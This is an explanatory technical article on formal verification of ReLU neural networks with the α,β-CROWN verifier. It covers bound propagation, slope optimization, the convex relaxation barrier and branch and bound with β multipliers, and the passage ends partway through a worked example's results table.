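# Proving and falsifying with α,β-CROWN: bound propagation and branch and bound in neural network verification

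## What does a neural network verifier decide, and why are its two answers different in kind?

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a trained neural network meets a requirement on every input in a given set. Testing covers only the inputs somebody has tried, and a network that does well in tests can still fail on inputs very close to ones it classifies correctly. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) reproduces a dashboard photograph of a red traffic light whose classification changes to green when a single pixel is altered. Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example. A verifier is a program that takes a network, a set of inputs and a requirement, and tries to determine whether any input in the set breaks the requirement.

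α,β-CROWN (read "alpha-beta-CROWN") is a verifier that computes guaranteed lower bounds on a network's output over a region of inputs and splits the region into smaller parts where the bound is too loose to settle the matter. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, name a team at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign under Xiangru Zhong and Huan Zhang as its developers, with UCLA, Drexel, Duke and RWTH Aachen as further institutions behind it, and rank it first in that year's competition.

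### From a requirement to the sign of a minimum

Most of the theory concerns ReLU networks. Each hidden layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives, adds a constant to each sum, and applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), to each result z. A ReLU is active when z is positive and outputs z, and it is inactive when z is negative and outputs 0. Training fixes the weights and constants before verification begins, so only the input x varies.

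For an image classifier, the usual region is a box. For a 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit labeled 7 and a small tolerance ε, the box contains every image whose 784 pixel values are each within ε of their original values. The property is that the network's score for 7 exceeds its score for each of the other nine digits. The network is locally robust at that image if the property holds throughout the box. Any point in the box where it fails is an adversarial example.

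Nine inequalities on ten outputs are awkward to handle, and Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, reduce them to one number. A single linear inequality on the outputs becomes an extra final layer that computes the left side minus the right side. Where several inequalities must hold together, the network takes the minimum of these differences, and where one of several is enough, it takes the maximum. Both operations fit inside a ReLU network, since max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b) and min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b). For the digit, the result is

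f(x) = the smallest value of (score of 7 − score of j) over the nine other digits j,

and the query becomes: f(x) is above 0 for every x in the region.

The same form applies to inputs other than images. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, verified networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. These networks take distances, angles and speeds as input, and the aircraft receives the advisory with the lowest score. One property requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and closing. Here f is the score of that advisory minus the smallest of the other scores. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, state the task of α,β-CROWN in the same form, with a box as the region, and allow f to combine a controller,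 a model of the system it steers and a stability condition.

Since f is continuous and the box includes its boundary, f has a lowest value somewhere in the box. If that minimum is above 0, the property holds. If it is 0 or less, the point where f reaches it is a counterexample. A verifier therefore only has to determine the sign of the minimum. The size of the minimum is the margin by which the property holds or fails, and proving a property that holds by a small margin generally requires much tighter bounds than proving one that holds by a large margin.

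### SAT, UNSAT and the answer in between

In the competition and much of the literature, the file that specifies a query describes the counterexample and leaves the desired behaviour implicit. The standard language for these files is VNN-LIB. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a query as satisfiable if some input makes every assertion in the file true, and unsatisfiable otherwise. For the query above, the assertions are that x lies in the region and that f(x) ≤ 0. SAT therefore means that a counterexample exists and the property fails, while UNSAT means that none exists and the property holds.

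The convention can be confusing at first because the favorable answer has the negative name. The specification also negates the robustness condition. Robustness requires the correct label to score higher than every other label, so the specification of a counterexample requires at least one other label to score as high as the correct one or higher.

A verifier may also return neither answer. Each competition query has a time limit, and α,β-CROWN reports "unknown" if it runs out of time before proving or refuting the property.

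Soundness and completeness describe how far one can rely on a verification method. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) calls an algorithm sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. Kwiatkowska and Zhang also require that a complete method never return "unknown" and that every violation it reports be real. This section uses their stricter definition because it is more convenient here. A sound verifier never answers UNSAT when a counterexample exists, and a complete verifier decides every query if it has enough time. Completeness assumes no time limit, so a complete verifier with a five-minute limit can time out on any hard query.

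An incomplete verifier may leave queries undecided however long it runs. The sound incomplete methods relevant to α,β-CROWN can prove some true properties but cannot refute false ones. A falsifier can refute a property by finding a counterexample, but it proves nothing if it finds none. Bunel and colleagues call such methods "unsound", a slightly unfortunate label because a counterexample from a falsifier is as valid as any other.

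### Why the question is hard

Without ReLUs, f would be a single affine function (a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant), and its minimum over a box would take one line of arithmetic. The difficulty comes from ReLUs that switch between active and inactive inside the region. If a ReLU's input stays on one side of 0 throughout the region, a verifier can replace the ReLU exactly with either the identity or the constant 0. A ReLU whose input can take both signs is called unstable. A verifier relies on computed bounds on that input, so loose bounds can make it treat a ReLU as unstable when the ReLU never switches.

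Suppose k ReLUs are unstable. Each has two possible states, so there are at most 2^k combinations, and f is affine on the part of the region where any one combination occurs. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) notes that for any exact method that distinguishes these states, the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of unstable ReLUs in the worst case. The collision-avoidance networks have 300 ReLUs each, so if all of them were unstable, there could be up to 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, combinations. Actual searches examine far fewer cases, because many combinations never occur and a good method can discard many others together. Katz and colleagues report that their solver could ignore many of the ReLUs during a search.

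No method is likely to avoid exponential time in the worst case. Katz and colleagues argued that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input satisfying given linear constraints on inputs and outputs is NP-complete. Nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on every instance of an NP-complete problem, and a fast algorithm for one such problem would give fast algorithms for all of them. Their argument starts from 3-SAT, the problem of assigning true or false to variables so that every clause in a list has at least one true alternative out of three. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate a clause, because 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) equals 1 if any of the three alternatives is 1, and 0 if none is. Adding up these values for n clauses gives a network whose output reaches n exactly when every clause is true. A fast way to decide whether the output can reach n would therefore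 also be a fast way to solve 3-SAT.

*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) repaired gaps in the proof. Network inputs are real numbers, so the construction needs a device that forces each one close to 0 or 1, but the original device also accepted every value in between. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with one that uses two ReLUs to compute |x − ½| − ½, which is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. They also showed that the problem is still NP-complete for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. But if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, which confirms that the ReLUs are what make it hard.

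The other repair concerns the difference between the two verdicts. A problem belongs to NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. Here "yes" means SAT, that a counterexample exists. Katz and colleagues proposed the counterexample itself as the certificate, but gave no limit on how many digits its coordinates might need. Sälzer and Lange instead used the on/off pattern of the ReLUs, which leaves only a linear program, solvable in polynomial time. Membership in NP therefore guarantees a short certificate for every SAT query, but not for UNSAT queries. If every UNSAT query also had a short, quickly checkable certificate, the complexity classes NP and co-NP would be equal, and most researchers believe they are not. Particular UNSAT queries may still have very short proofs, and a practical verifier depends on encountering many of them.

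### A network with three ReLUs

A network small enough to draw by hand will serve to test these ideas. It has one input x, which ranges over the interval from 0 to 1, and three hidden ReLUs:

f(x) = δ − ReLU(x − 0.4) + 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(x − 0.6).

The graph of f is a flat line at height δ with a V-shaped dip, 0.2 wide and 0.1 deep. Changing δ shifts the whole graph up or down. From x = 0 to x = 0.4 all three ReLUs are inactive and f equals δ. Beyond 0.4 the first ReLU is active, and f falls with slope −1 until it reaches δ − 0.1 at x = 0.5. There the second becomes active, and its weight of 2 changes the slope to +1, so f is back at δ when x = 0.6. The third then becomes active and returns the slope to 0, so f stays at δ up to x = 1.

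All three ReLUs are unstable, since each one's input changes sign between x = 0 and x = 1. They could have up to 2³ = 8 combinations of states, but only four occur because the ReLUs switch on in a fixed order as x grows.

With δ = 0.15 the minimum is 0.05, so the property "f(x) is above 0 for every x from 0 to 1" holds and the correct verdict is UNSAT. With δ = 0.09 the minimum is −0.01, so the correct verdict is SAT. The counterexamples then fill only the interval from 0.49 to 0.51, which is 2% of the region.

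### One point, or every point

When δ = 0.09, one evaluation is enough to check a claim that x = 0.5 is a counterexample: f(0.5) = 0.09 − 0.1 + 0 − 0 = −0.01, and 0.5 lies in the region. How the point was found doesn't matter. Checking a counterexample for a large network also takes only one run on one input. The VNN-COMP organizers do this with ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing networks, and when two tools disagree, they put the burden of proof on the one that reports a violation. Rounding can make the result uncertain where f is almost exactly 0, but elsewhere the check leaves little room for dispute.

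Finding the point is harder, because random sampling can miss it. If we draw 100 inputs at random from the interval, the probability that none falls between 0.49 and 0.51 is 0.98^100, or about 13%. Sampling can do far worse in a box with 784 dimensions.

With δ = 0.15, no single evaluation can settle the question. Finding that f(0.5) = 0.05 shows only that 0.5 is not a counterexample, and a million more evaluations would check only a million more points. Bunel and colleagues stress that the task is to prove that no counterexample can exist, which is more than failing to find one. Checking the corners of the region is not enough either. A box in 784 dimensions has about 10^236 corners, and even checking all of them could miss a counterexample. With δ = 0.09, for example, f is positive at both ends of the interval and negative in the middle.

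A proof has to give a reason that covers every point at once. This is easy for the small network because f is a straight line on each of its four pieces, so its lowest value on a piece is at one of the ends. The values at 0, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 1 are 0.15, 0.15, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.15. These are all positive, so f is positive everywhere between them too. The proof depends on f being straight between these points, and the same five values would not be enough for a network that bent at other places.

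Under VNN-LIB 2.0, as Roy and colleagues define it, a solver that returns SAT must also supply the satisfying input, but one that returns UNSAT supplies only the verdict, so the user has to trust the solver's reasoning and its implementation. Many solvers also treat the network as a function on the real numbers, although the computer that runs the network will use rounded arithmetic.

Listing the pieces was feasible because there were only four. With k unstable ReLUs there can be as many as 2^k, so α,β-CROWN uses lower bounds that hold across many pieces at once.

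## How does CROWN compute a guaranteed lower bound?

CROWN is the bounding procedure inside α,β-CROWN. It encloses every unstable ReLU between two straight lines, combines these lines into one linear function that lies on or below f throughout the region, and computes that function's minimum over the region. This bound cannot exceed the true minimum of f, so the property holds if the bound is above 0. Replacing a ReLU with linear bounds is called a relaxation, and the difference between the true minimum and the computed bound is the relaxation gap. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced the method in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*.

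### Two lines around a ReLU

Suppose the verifier already has guaranteed limits l and u on the input z of a hidden ReLU, so that l ≤ z ≤ u everywhere in the region. Only an unstable ReLU, for which l is negative and u is positive, needs an approximation, and CROWN uses

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), where α is any number from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). It is a valid upper bound because the ReLU is convex, so its graph never rises above a segment joining two of its points. It is also the tightest straight upper bound, since any other valid line must be at least as high at both ends.

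The lower line passes through the origin with a slope α between 0 and 1. When z is positive, αz is at most z, and when z is negative, αz is at most 0, so the line stays on or below the ReLU. The bound is therefore valid for every α in this range, though a poor choice can make it looser.

The line with α = 0 is exact for negative z and the line with α = 1 is exact for positive z, so no single lower line is best everywhere. Zhang and colleagues chose the α that minimizes the area between the lower line and the ReLU. This area is ½(1 − α)u² + ½αl², so they set α = 1 if u is at least |l|, and α = 0 otherwise. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, always gave the lower line the same slope as the upper one. Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods by searching for the largest tolerance ε at which each could still certify an image. For a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color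 photographs, the average certified ε rose from 0.00134 with Fast-Lin to 0.00169 with CROWN, an improvement of 26%.

### From the output back to the input

The output f is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's ReLU outputs, plus a constant. CROWN bounds this sum from below by bounding each term from below. It replaces a ReLU's output with the lower line if its coefficient is positive and with the upper line if its coefficient is negative, since a negative coefficient makes the term smallest when the output is largest. This gives a linear lower bound on f in terms of the inputs to that ReLU layer.

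Each of those inputs is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, and substituting that sum does not loosen the bound. CROWN then collects the coefficients, chooses a line for each ReLU in the earlier layer, and repeats these steps until only the network's input x remains.

The choice of line depends on the coefficient accumulated so far, which can differ in sign from the weight in the network. Take a term −2·ReLU(z) with z between −1 and 1, where z = 3p − q and p and q are ReLU outputs of the previous layer. The coefficient −2 is negative, so the upper line 0.5z + 0.5 applies, and

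−2·ReLU(z) ≥ −z − 1 = −3p + q − 1.

The weight of q in the network is −1, but its accumulated coefficient is +1. CROWN therefore uses the lower line for q and the upper line for p.

At the end of the process, f(x) ≥ a·x + b for every x in the region, where a is a list of coefficients and b is a number. Minimizing this function over a box is easy because each input can be treated separately: an input with a positive coefficient goes to its lower limit, and one with a negative coefficient goes to its upper limit. For a box that extends ε in every direction from an image x₀, the minimum is

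a·x₀ + b − ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + … + |aₙ|).

This step is exact. All the looseness comes from the lines drawn around the ReLUs.

A simpler method, interval arithmetic, pushes a separate range for each neuron forward through the network. Suppose two neurons both equal x, with x between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. Interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1, while backward substitution gives x − x = 0. According to Li and colleagues, backward substitution gives tighter bounds because it preserves linear dependencies.

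### Where the intermediate bounds come from

To draw the lines for a hidden ReLU, CROWN needs lower and upper bounds, l and u, on the ReLU's input. It computes these intermediate bounds with the same procedure, treating that input as the output of a shorter network that ends there. Backward substitution gives l, and a second substitution with the roles of the two lines exchanged gives u.

The calculation goes from the first layer to the last. Inputs to the first hidden layer are affine functions of x, so their limits over a box are exact. Those limits determine the lines for the first layer, which give the limits for the second layer, and so on. Each set of limits is valid if the earlier ones are, so the final bound is valid too, at least in exact arithmetic.

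However, the errors accumulate. From the second layer on, the limits are usually wider than the true range, and wider limits raise the upper line. At z = 0, a ReLU outputs 0, but the upper line is at 0.5 if the limits are −1 and 1, and at 1 if they are −2 and 2. This extra height widens the limits of every later layer.

Intermediate bounds also take up most of the computation. Li and colleagues say that one backward substitution takes about as long as an ordinary gradient calculation, but every hidden neuron needs its own substitutions. For a network with m layers of n neurons each, Zhang and colleagues give a total running time that grows as m²n³, which is polynomial but substantial for a wide network. The running time grows quadratically with depth because each additional layer requires another backward pass through all the layers before it.

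### Networks with other operations

Backward substitution works for any operation that can be bounded below and above by linear functions. Zhang and colleagues derived such bounds for tanh, sigmoid and arctan, whose S-shaped graphs are convex for negative inputs and concave for positive ones. If the range of z is entirely positive, the line joining the ends of the graph over that range is a lower bound, and the tangent at any point in that range is an upper bound. If the range is entirely negative, the roles are reversed. If the range contains 0, each bound is a line that passes through one end of the graph and is tangent to the curve on the other side of 0. A short numerical search finds the point of tangency.

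Multiplication is less obvious, since the product of two varying quantities is not linear in them. If x is at least l₁ and y is at least l₂, then (x − l₁)(y − l₂) cannot be negative, and expanding the product gives

xy ≥ l₂x + l₁y − l₁l₂.

The upper limits of x and y give another valid inequality, and any weighted average of the two is also valid. The weight is an adjustable parameter, much like α.

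α,β-CROWN computes its bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA, short for automatic linear relaxation based perturbation analysis. It represents a function as a computation graph, in which each node is an elementary operation and each edge carries a result to the next operation. The library needs only a pair of linear limits for each type of node. Li and colleagues list convolutions, matrix products, division, softmax and trigonometric functions among the supported operations, which is enough to express residual networks and transformers. The library can also add the steps of the chain rule to the graph and then bound the derivatives of a network, which some stability proofs in control require. Soundness carries over to all of these cases, but tightness depends on how well the linear limits fit each operation.

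### The bound for the example network

The network with three ReLUs from the previous section is

f(x) = δ − ReLU(x − 0.4) + 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(x − 0.6), with x from 0 to 1.

The inputs of its ReLUs range from −0.4 to 0.6, from −0.5 to 0.5 and from −0.6 to 0.4. There is only one hidden layer, so these intermediate bounds are exact. ReLU(x − 0.4) and ReLU(x − 0.6) have negative coefficients and take their upper lines, which simplify to 0.6x and 0.4x. ReLU(x − 0.5) has the coefficient 2 and takes its lower line, α(x − 0.5). Together they give

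f(x) ≥ δ − 0.6x + 2α(x − 0.5) − 0.4x = δ − α + (2α − 1)x.

With α = 0 the bound is δ − x, which falls to δ − 1 at x = 1. With α = 1 it is δ − 1 + x, which has the same minimum, at x = 0. With α = 0.5 the slope is zero and the bound is δ − 0.5 everywhere. No α gives a higher minimum than this, but the true minimum is δ − 0.1.

The area rule gives a poor bound here. The limits of x − 0.5 are equally far from 0, so every α leaves the same area between the line and the ReLU, and the rule as Zhang and colleagues state it picks α = 1. The resulting bound, δ − 1, is no better than the one from interval arithmetic. Fast-Lin's slope happens to be 0.5, which gives the best bound. The example is unusually symmetric, but it shows the weakness of choosing α for one ReLU at a time, because the best α depends on how the lines add up.

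Whether a proof succeeds can depend on the choice of α. With δ = 0.6, the property holds by a margin of 0.5. CROWN proves it with α = 0.5, where the lower bound is 0.1, but not with α = 0 or α = 1, where the bound is −0.4. With δ = 0.15, the property still holds, but the best bound any α gives is −0.35, so CROWN cannot prove it in one pass.

### Improving α by gradient ascent

*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method, now called α-CROWN, that optimizes the slopes. The lower bound is a function of all the α values, and the method adjusts them by gradient ascent to raise it. In the example, the bound is δ − 1 + α up to α = 0.5 and δ − α beyond that, so it peaks at α = 0.5. At the starting point α = 1, the gradient is −1. Two steps of size 0.25 lower α to 0.75 and then to 0.5, which raises the bound from δ − 1 to δ − 0.75 and then to δ − 0.5.

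A large network can have thousands of unstable ReLUs, each with an adjustable slope wherever a substitution uses its lower line. α-CROWN adjusts all these slopes by gradient ascent on the bound, computing the gradients with the same software used to train networks. After each step, it moves any slope outside the range from 0 to 1 back to the nearest end. Xu and colleagues used 100 steps for the initial bound on the whole region and 10 for each part the region was later split into. The ascent need not converge, because the bound is valid at every step and the verifier can stop once the bound is above 0.

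The usual alternative was linear programming, which minimizes a linear function subject to linear inequalities. A linear program (LP) can impose both ReLU(z) ≥ 0 and ReLU(z) ≥ z instead of choosing one lower line. Together with the upper line, these constraints enclose the ReLU in a triangle. For the example network, the LP minimizes δ − x + 2·max(0, x − 0.5). The minimum, at x = 0.5, is δ − 0.5, the same value that α-CROWN reaches with its best slope.

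*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) related the slopes to the LP's dual variables, which are multipliers that turn the LP's constraints into a lower bound on its minimum. Xu and colleagues note that, because of this relation, the best slopes can match the LP's answer if both methods use the same intermediate bounds.

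Backward substitution is better suited to GPUs than LP solving is. It consists mainly of matrix multiplications, with a sign check at each ReLU, and GPUs already perform these operations in bulk when they run or train networks. A GPU can also process many regions in one batch, because each region needs the same calculation with different numbers. A general-purpose LP solver works through a long series of steps that depend on one another, and *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes LP verifiers as hard to parallelize on GPUs. Xu and colleagues say that optimizing the slopes on a GPU can be one or two orders of magnitude faster than solving an LP.

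### How α-CROWN can give a tighter bound than a linear program

Xu and colleagues found that an approximate ascent can give a higher lower bound than the LP, even though a solver minimizes the LP exactly, because the LP, unlike the ascent, has to treat the intermediate bounds l and u as fixed numbers. The upper line contains the fraction u/(u − l), so the problem would no longer be linear if l and u were variables.

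α-CROWN computes the intermediate bounds by backward substitution, so they depend on the slopes in earlier layers. Changing an early slope can narrow the limits of a later ReLU, which lowers that ReLU's upper line and shrinks its triangle. The gradient includes this indirect effect, so gradient ascent improves the relaxation while searching for the best bound within it.

Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a run of 200 steps. With its initial slopes, set by a quick rule, α-CROWN gave a much looser bound than the LP. Its bound soon became tighter than the LP's, which relied on intermediate bounds computed from those initial slopes. A new LP built with the improved intermediate bounds was slightly tighter than α-CROWN, so α-CROWN's advantage had come from better intermediate bounds. The three-ReLU network cannot benefit in this way because its intermediate bounds are already exact.

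### The gap that remains

Even the best slope leaves a relaxation gap of 0.4 in the example. At x = 0.5, where the LP has its minimum, the upper lines bound ReLU(x − 0.4) by 0.3 and ReLU(x − 0.6) by 0.2, but the true values are 0.1 and 0. Each bound is 0.2 too high, and these two errors add up to the whole gap.

The value 0.3 is the average of the true outputs of ReLU(x − 0.4) at x = 0 and x = 1, and 0.2 is the same average for ReLU(x − 0.6). For ReLU(x − 0.5) that average would be 0.25, but the relaxation sets it to 0, its true value at x = 0.5. The relaxation allows each value for its own ReLU, but the three values cannot all be averages over the same set of inputs. The tightest convex relaxation of all three ReLUs jointly would give the true minimum, δ − 0.1.

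Salman and colleagues studied how much this kind of loss matters in practice. They first showed that a large family of methods, including CROWN and Fast-Lin, cannot give a better bound than the tightest LP that relaxes each ReLU separately. They call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. They also proved that applying duality to the original problem, before replacing any ReLU, gives the same bound and so does not get around the barrier.

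They then computed the limit itself with a procedure called LP-ALL, which solves LPs for the lower and upper bounds of every hidden neuron and then more LPs for the output. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 nodes. One set measured robust error, the share of test images for which the network gives a wrong answer somewhere within the tolerance ε. An attack gives a lower bound on this share by finding counterexamples, and a verifier gives an upper bound by proving that images are safe. The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows the network's gradient toward a violation while staying inside the region. The comparison also included an exact solver with a one-hour time limit and a fast greedy method from the same family as CROWN.

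The table shows results for a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, tested on the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset.

| Training of the network | ε | PGD, lower limit | Exact solver, lower and upper limits | LP-ALL, upper limit | Greedy method, upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43% to 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25% to 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
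| To make a relaxed bound tight | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% (exact) | 17.24% | 18.32% |

For the network trained on adversarial examples, LP-ALL proved 38% of the images safe, about ten percentage points more than the greedy method. The exact solver proved at least 65% safe. So for about 27% of the images, the property was provable, but no method within the family could have proved it in one pass.

Salman and colleagues also estimated the largest tolerance at which each image is safe. For MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the smallest tolerance at which PGD found a counterexample was 1.5 to 5 times the certified tolerance. This comparison used only ten images from each dataset, and some of the gap could be due to PGD missing closer counterexamples. The robust-error results are stronger evidence because exact solving showed that the relaxation caused many of the failures.

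The last row of the table shows that the barrier's severity varies between networks. When training favored tight relaxed bounds, LP-ALL came within three percentage points of the exact answer. A single pass may be good enough for such networks, and Salman and colleagues say that the barrier could be a problem for some applications but not others.

Even when it jointly optimizes the intermediate bounds, α-CROWN can only approach this limit, though it does so with much less computation than LP-ALL. It can beat an LP with loose intermediate bounds, but LP-ALL tightens every intermediate bound as far as separate relaxations allow.

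Getting tighter bounds than this requires more information than one triangle per ReLU. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) reports a stronger relaxation of single neurons and a fast propagation method based on it that beat the best result possible under the original barrier. Other methods add constraints that link several ReLUs, such as the cutting planes α,β-CROWN can use. Salman and colleagues suggested combining relaxation with branch and bound, where the verifier splits an unstable ReLU into its active and inactive cases and doesn't have to relax it in either.

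## How do splits and the β multipliers turn a loose bound into a proof?

Branch and bound removes relaxations one ReLU at a time. The verifier splits the region into a part where a chosen unstable ReLU is active and a part where it is inactive, then bounds f on each part. If f is above 0 on both parts, it is above 0 on the whole region. Branch and bound goes back to a 1960 optimization paper by Land and Doig. Bunel and colleagues showed that several earlier neural network verifiers, including Reluplex, were special cases of it.

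### The algorithm

The version that Wang and colleagues describe keeps a list of subdomains that it has not yet proved safe. At the start the list holds only the whole region, with the lower bound that α-CROWN gives for it. If that bound is above 0, the proof is finished. Otherwise the verifier repeats four steps:

1. Take a subdomain from the list and choose a ReLU that is still unstable there.
2. Split the subdomain in two, adding the constraint z ≥ 0 on one side and z < 0 on the other, where z is the input of the chosen ReLU.
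3. Compute a lower bound on f over each new subdomain.
4. Discard every new subdomain whose bound is above 0 and put the others on the list.

When the list is empty, the verifier returns UNSAT, because the discarded subdomains together cover the region. It also stops if it finds a counterexample or reaches a time or memory limit. Wang and colleagues processed subdomains on a GPU in batches of 8 to 4,096, depending on the network.

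Stopping early still gives a valid lower bound. If the lowest bound on the list is −0.02 when time runs out, the verifier has proved that f is at least −0.02 throughout the region. That is not enough for UNSAT, but it may be much tighter than the bound from a single pass.

Each round of splitting can double the number of subdomains, so 30 rounds could produce about a billion if the verifier discarded none. The search is practical only if the bounds are tight enough for the verifier to discard most subdomains early.

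### What CROWN loses when a ReLU is split

In the part where z ≥ 0, the verifier can replace ReLU(z) with z exactly, which CROWN does by treating the lower limit of z as 0. The split also excludes every input for which z is negative, but CROWN cannot use this constraint. Its last step minimizes a linear function over a box by moving each input separately to one end of its range, and that method cannot enforce a condition such as 3x₁ − 2x₂ ≥ 0, which depends on both inputs at once. CROWN therefore minimizes over the whole box, including points outside the subdomain.

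The result is valid, since a minimum over a larger set cannot be higher, but it can be very loose. The example network shows how much this can matter:

f(x) = δ − ReLU(x − 0.4) + 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(x − 0.6), with x from 0 to 1.

Suppose the verifier splits ReLU(x − 0.5) and keeps the old limits for the other two ReLUs, whose upper lines are 0.6x and 0.4x. In the active half, 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) becomes 2x − 1, so

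f(x) ≥ δ − 0.6x + (2x − 1) − 0.4x = δ − 1 + x.

In this half x is at least 0.5, so the right side is at least δ − 0.5. But CROWN minimizes over all x from 0 to 1 and gets δ − 1, at x = 0. In the inactive half the linear bound is δ − x, and CROWN again gets δ − 1, at x = 1. Both bounds are worse than the δ − 0.5 that α-CROWN gave for the whole region before the split.

A linear program doesn't have this difficulty, because a split constraint is just another linear inequality. Many earlier branch-and-bound verifiers therefore called an LP solver for every subdomain, which made them slower. Xu and colleagues had used CROWN on the GPU instead, but left the split constraints out of the bounds. β-CROWN restores the constraints without calling an LP solver.

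### Adding the constraint with a multiplier

Let g(x) be a linear lower bound on f that is valid in the subdomain where z(x) ≥ 0, and let β be any number that is 0 or more. Throughout the subdomain −βz(x) is at most 0, so

g(x) − βz(x) ≤ g(x) ≤ f(x).

The left side is therefore another valid lower bound on f in the subdomain, and so is its minimum over the whole box. Outside the subdomain z is negative, so −βz is positive and raises the function at exactly the points CROWN should have excluded. For the side where z < 0, the term is +βz, and the same argument applies. In optimization, β is called a Lagrange multiplier.

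For the active half of the example, the new function is

δ − 1 + x − β(x − 0.5) = δ − 1 + 0.5β + (1 − β)x.

Its minimum over x from 0 to 1 is δ − 1 + 0.5β when β ≤ 1 and δ − 0.5β when β > 1. With β = 0 this is CROWN's bound, δ − 1. The bound is highest at β = 1, where the x terms cancel and leave δ − 0.5. This is the true minimum of the linear function on the half where x ≥ 0.5. For the inactive half, δ − x + β(x − 0.5) also gives δ − 0.5 at β = 1.

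In a deeper network, z depends on x through earlier ReLUs, so βz is not a linear function of x. Wang and colleagues solve this by adding the term during the backward pass. After the pass has gone back through a layer of ReLUs, the lower bound is a weighted sum of those ReLUs' inputs. β-CROWN then subtracts β from the input's coefficient if the ReLU is split active and adds β if it is split inactive, using a separate β for each split ReLU. The pass continues through the earlier layers, relaxing the extra terms along with everything else.

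In the term −2·ReLU(z) from the previous section, z = 3p − q, where p and q are ReLU outputs of the layer before. If the verifier splits this ReLU into its inactive case, the term is 0, and plain CROWN drops p and q from this part of the calculation. β-CROWN keeps βz = 3βp − βq. If p and q appear nowhere else, it substitutes the lower line for p and the upper line for q. The constraint z < 0 can still affect the bound after several more layers of substitution.

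At the input, the result has the form

f(x) ≥ (a + Pβ)·x + r·β + c for every x in the subdomain,

where β is now the list of all multipliers. The matrix P records how each multiplier changes the coefficients of x, and r records how each one changes the constant. For a box that extends ε in every direction from x₀, the minimum is

a·x₀ + c + (Pᵀx₀ + r)·β − ε‖a + Pβ‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values. Setting every β to 0 gives back CROWN's formula. According to Wang and colleagues, an existing CROWN implementation needs only a small change, and one pass has the same asymptotic cost as before.

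### Optimizing α and β together

β-CROWN extends the gradient ascent of α-CROWN to the multipliers and resets any β that becomes negative to 0. Wang and colleagues used 20 steps. When they switched parts of the optimization off on three small CIFAR-10 networks, they found that optimizing β mattered more than optimizing α, and that optimizing both gave the best results.

Wang and colleagues also proved that if the intermediate bounds are fixed, the best α and β give exactly the minimum of the LP that relaxes each remaining unstable ReLU with a triangle and includes all the split constraints. The proof uses LP duality. Each β is the dual variable of one split constraint. Each α is the ratio γ/(μ + γ), where μ is the dual variable of the constraint ReLU(z) ≥ 0 and γ is that of ReLU(z) ≥ z. Any choice of α and β therefore corresponds to a point in the dual problem, and the dual optimum equals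 the LP's minimum.

Twenty steps of ascent will usually stop a little short of that optimum. But β-CROWN can exceed the LP's value if it also optimizes the intermediate bounds, as α-CROWN can. Each hidden neuron then has its own slopes and multipliers for computing its bounds, and the number of these parameters grows with the square of both depth and width. Wang and colleagues reduced that number by letting all neurons in a layer share one set.

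### The proof for the example network

For δ = 0.15, the bound with β = 1 is −0.35 on each half. α-CROWN had already reached this value without splitting, so the multipliers have only recovered what the bound lost in the split. The split did not improve the bound because the whole gap comes from the upper lines of the other two ReLUs, and those lines are still computed for the full range of x from 0 to 1.

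Now suppose the verifier also recomputes the intermediate bounds on each half. In the inactive half x is at most 0.5, so x − 0.6 lies between −0.6 and −0.1. ReLU(x − 0.6) is therefore inactive throughout and contributes 0. The input x − 0.4 now lies between −0.4 and 0.1, which lowers the upper line of ReLU(x − 0.4) from 0.6x to 0.2x. This gives

f(x) ≥ δ − 0.2x,

which is lowest at x = 0.5, with the value δ − 0.1.

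In the active half, x − 0.4 lies between 0.1 and 0.6, so ReLU(x − 0.4) is active throughout. The input x − 0.6 lies between −0.1 and 0.4, and the upper line of its ReLU is 0.8(x − 0.5). Then

f(x) ≥ δ − (x − 0.4) + 2(x − 0.5) − 0.8(x − 0.5) = δ − 0.2 + 0.2x,

which is again lowest at x = 0.5, with the value δ − 0.1. In both halves β = 0.2 gives this value even if the last minimization runs over the whole interval from 0 to 1.

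| Calculation | Lower bound | With δ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| No split, best α | δ − 0.5 | −0.35 |
| Split, old intermediate bounds, β = 0 | δ − 1 | −0.85 |
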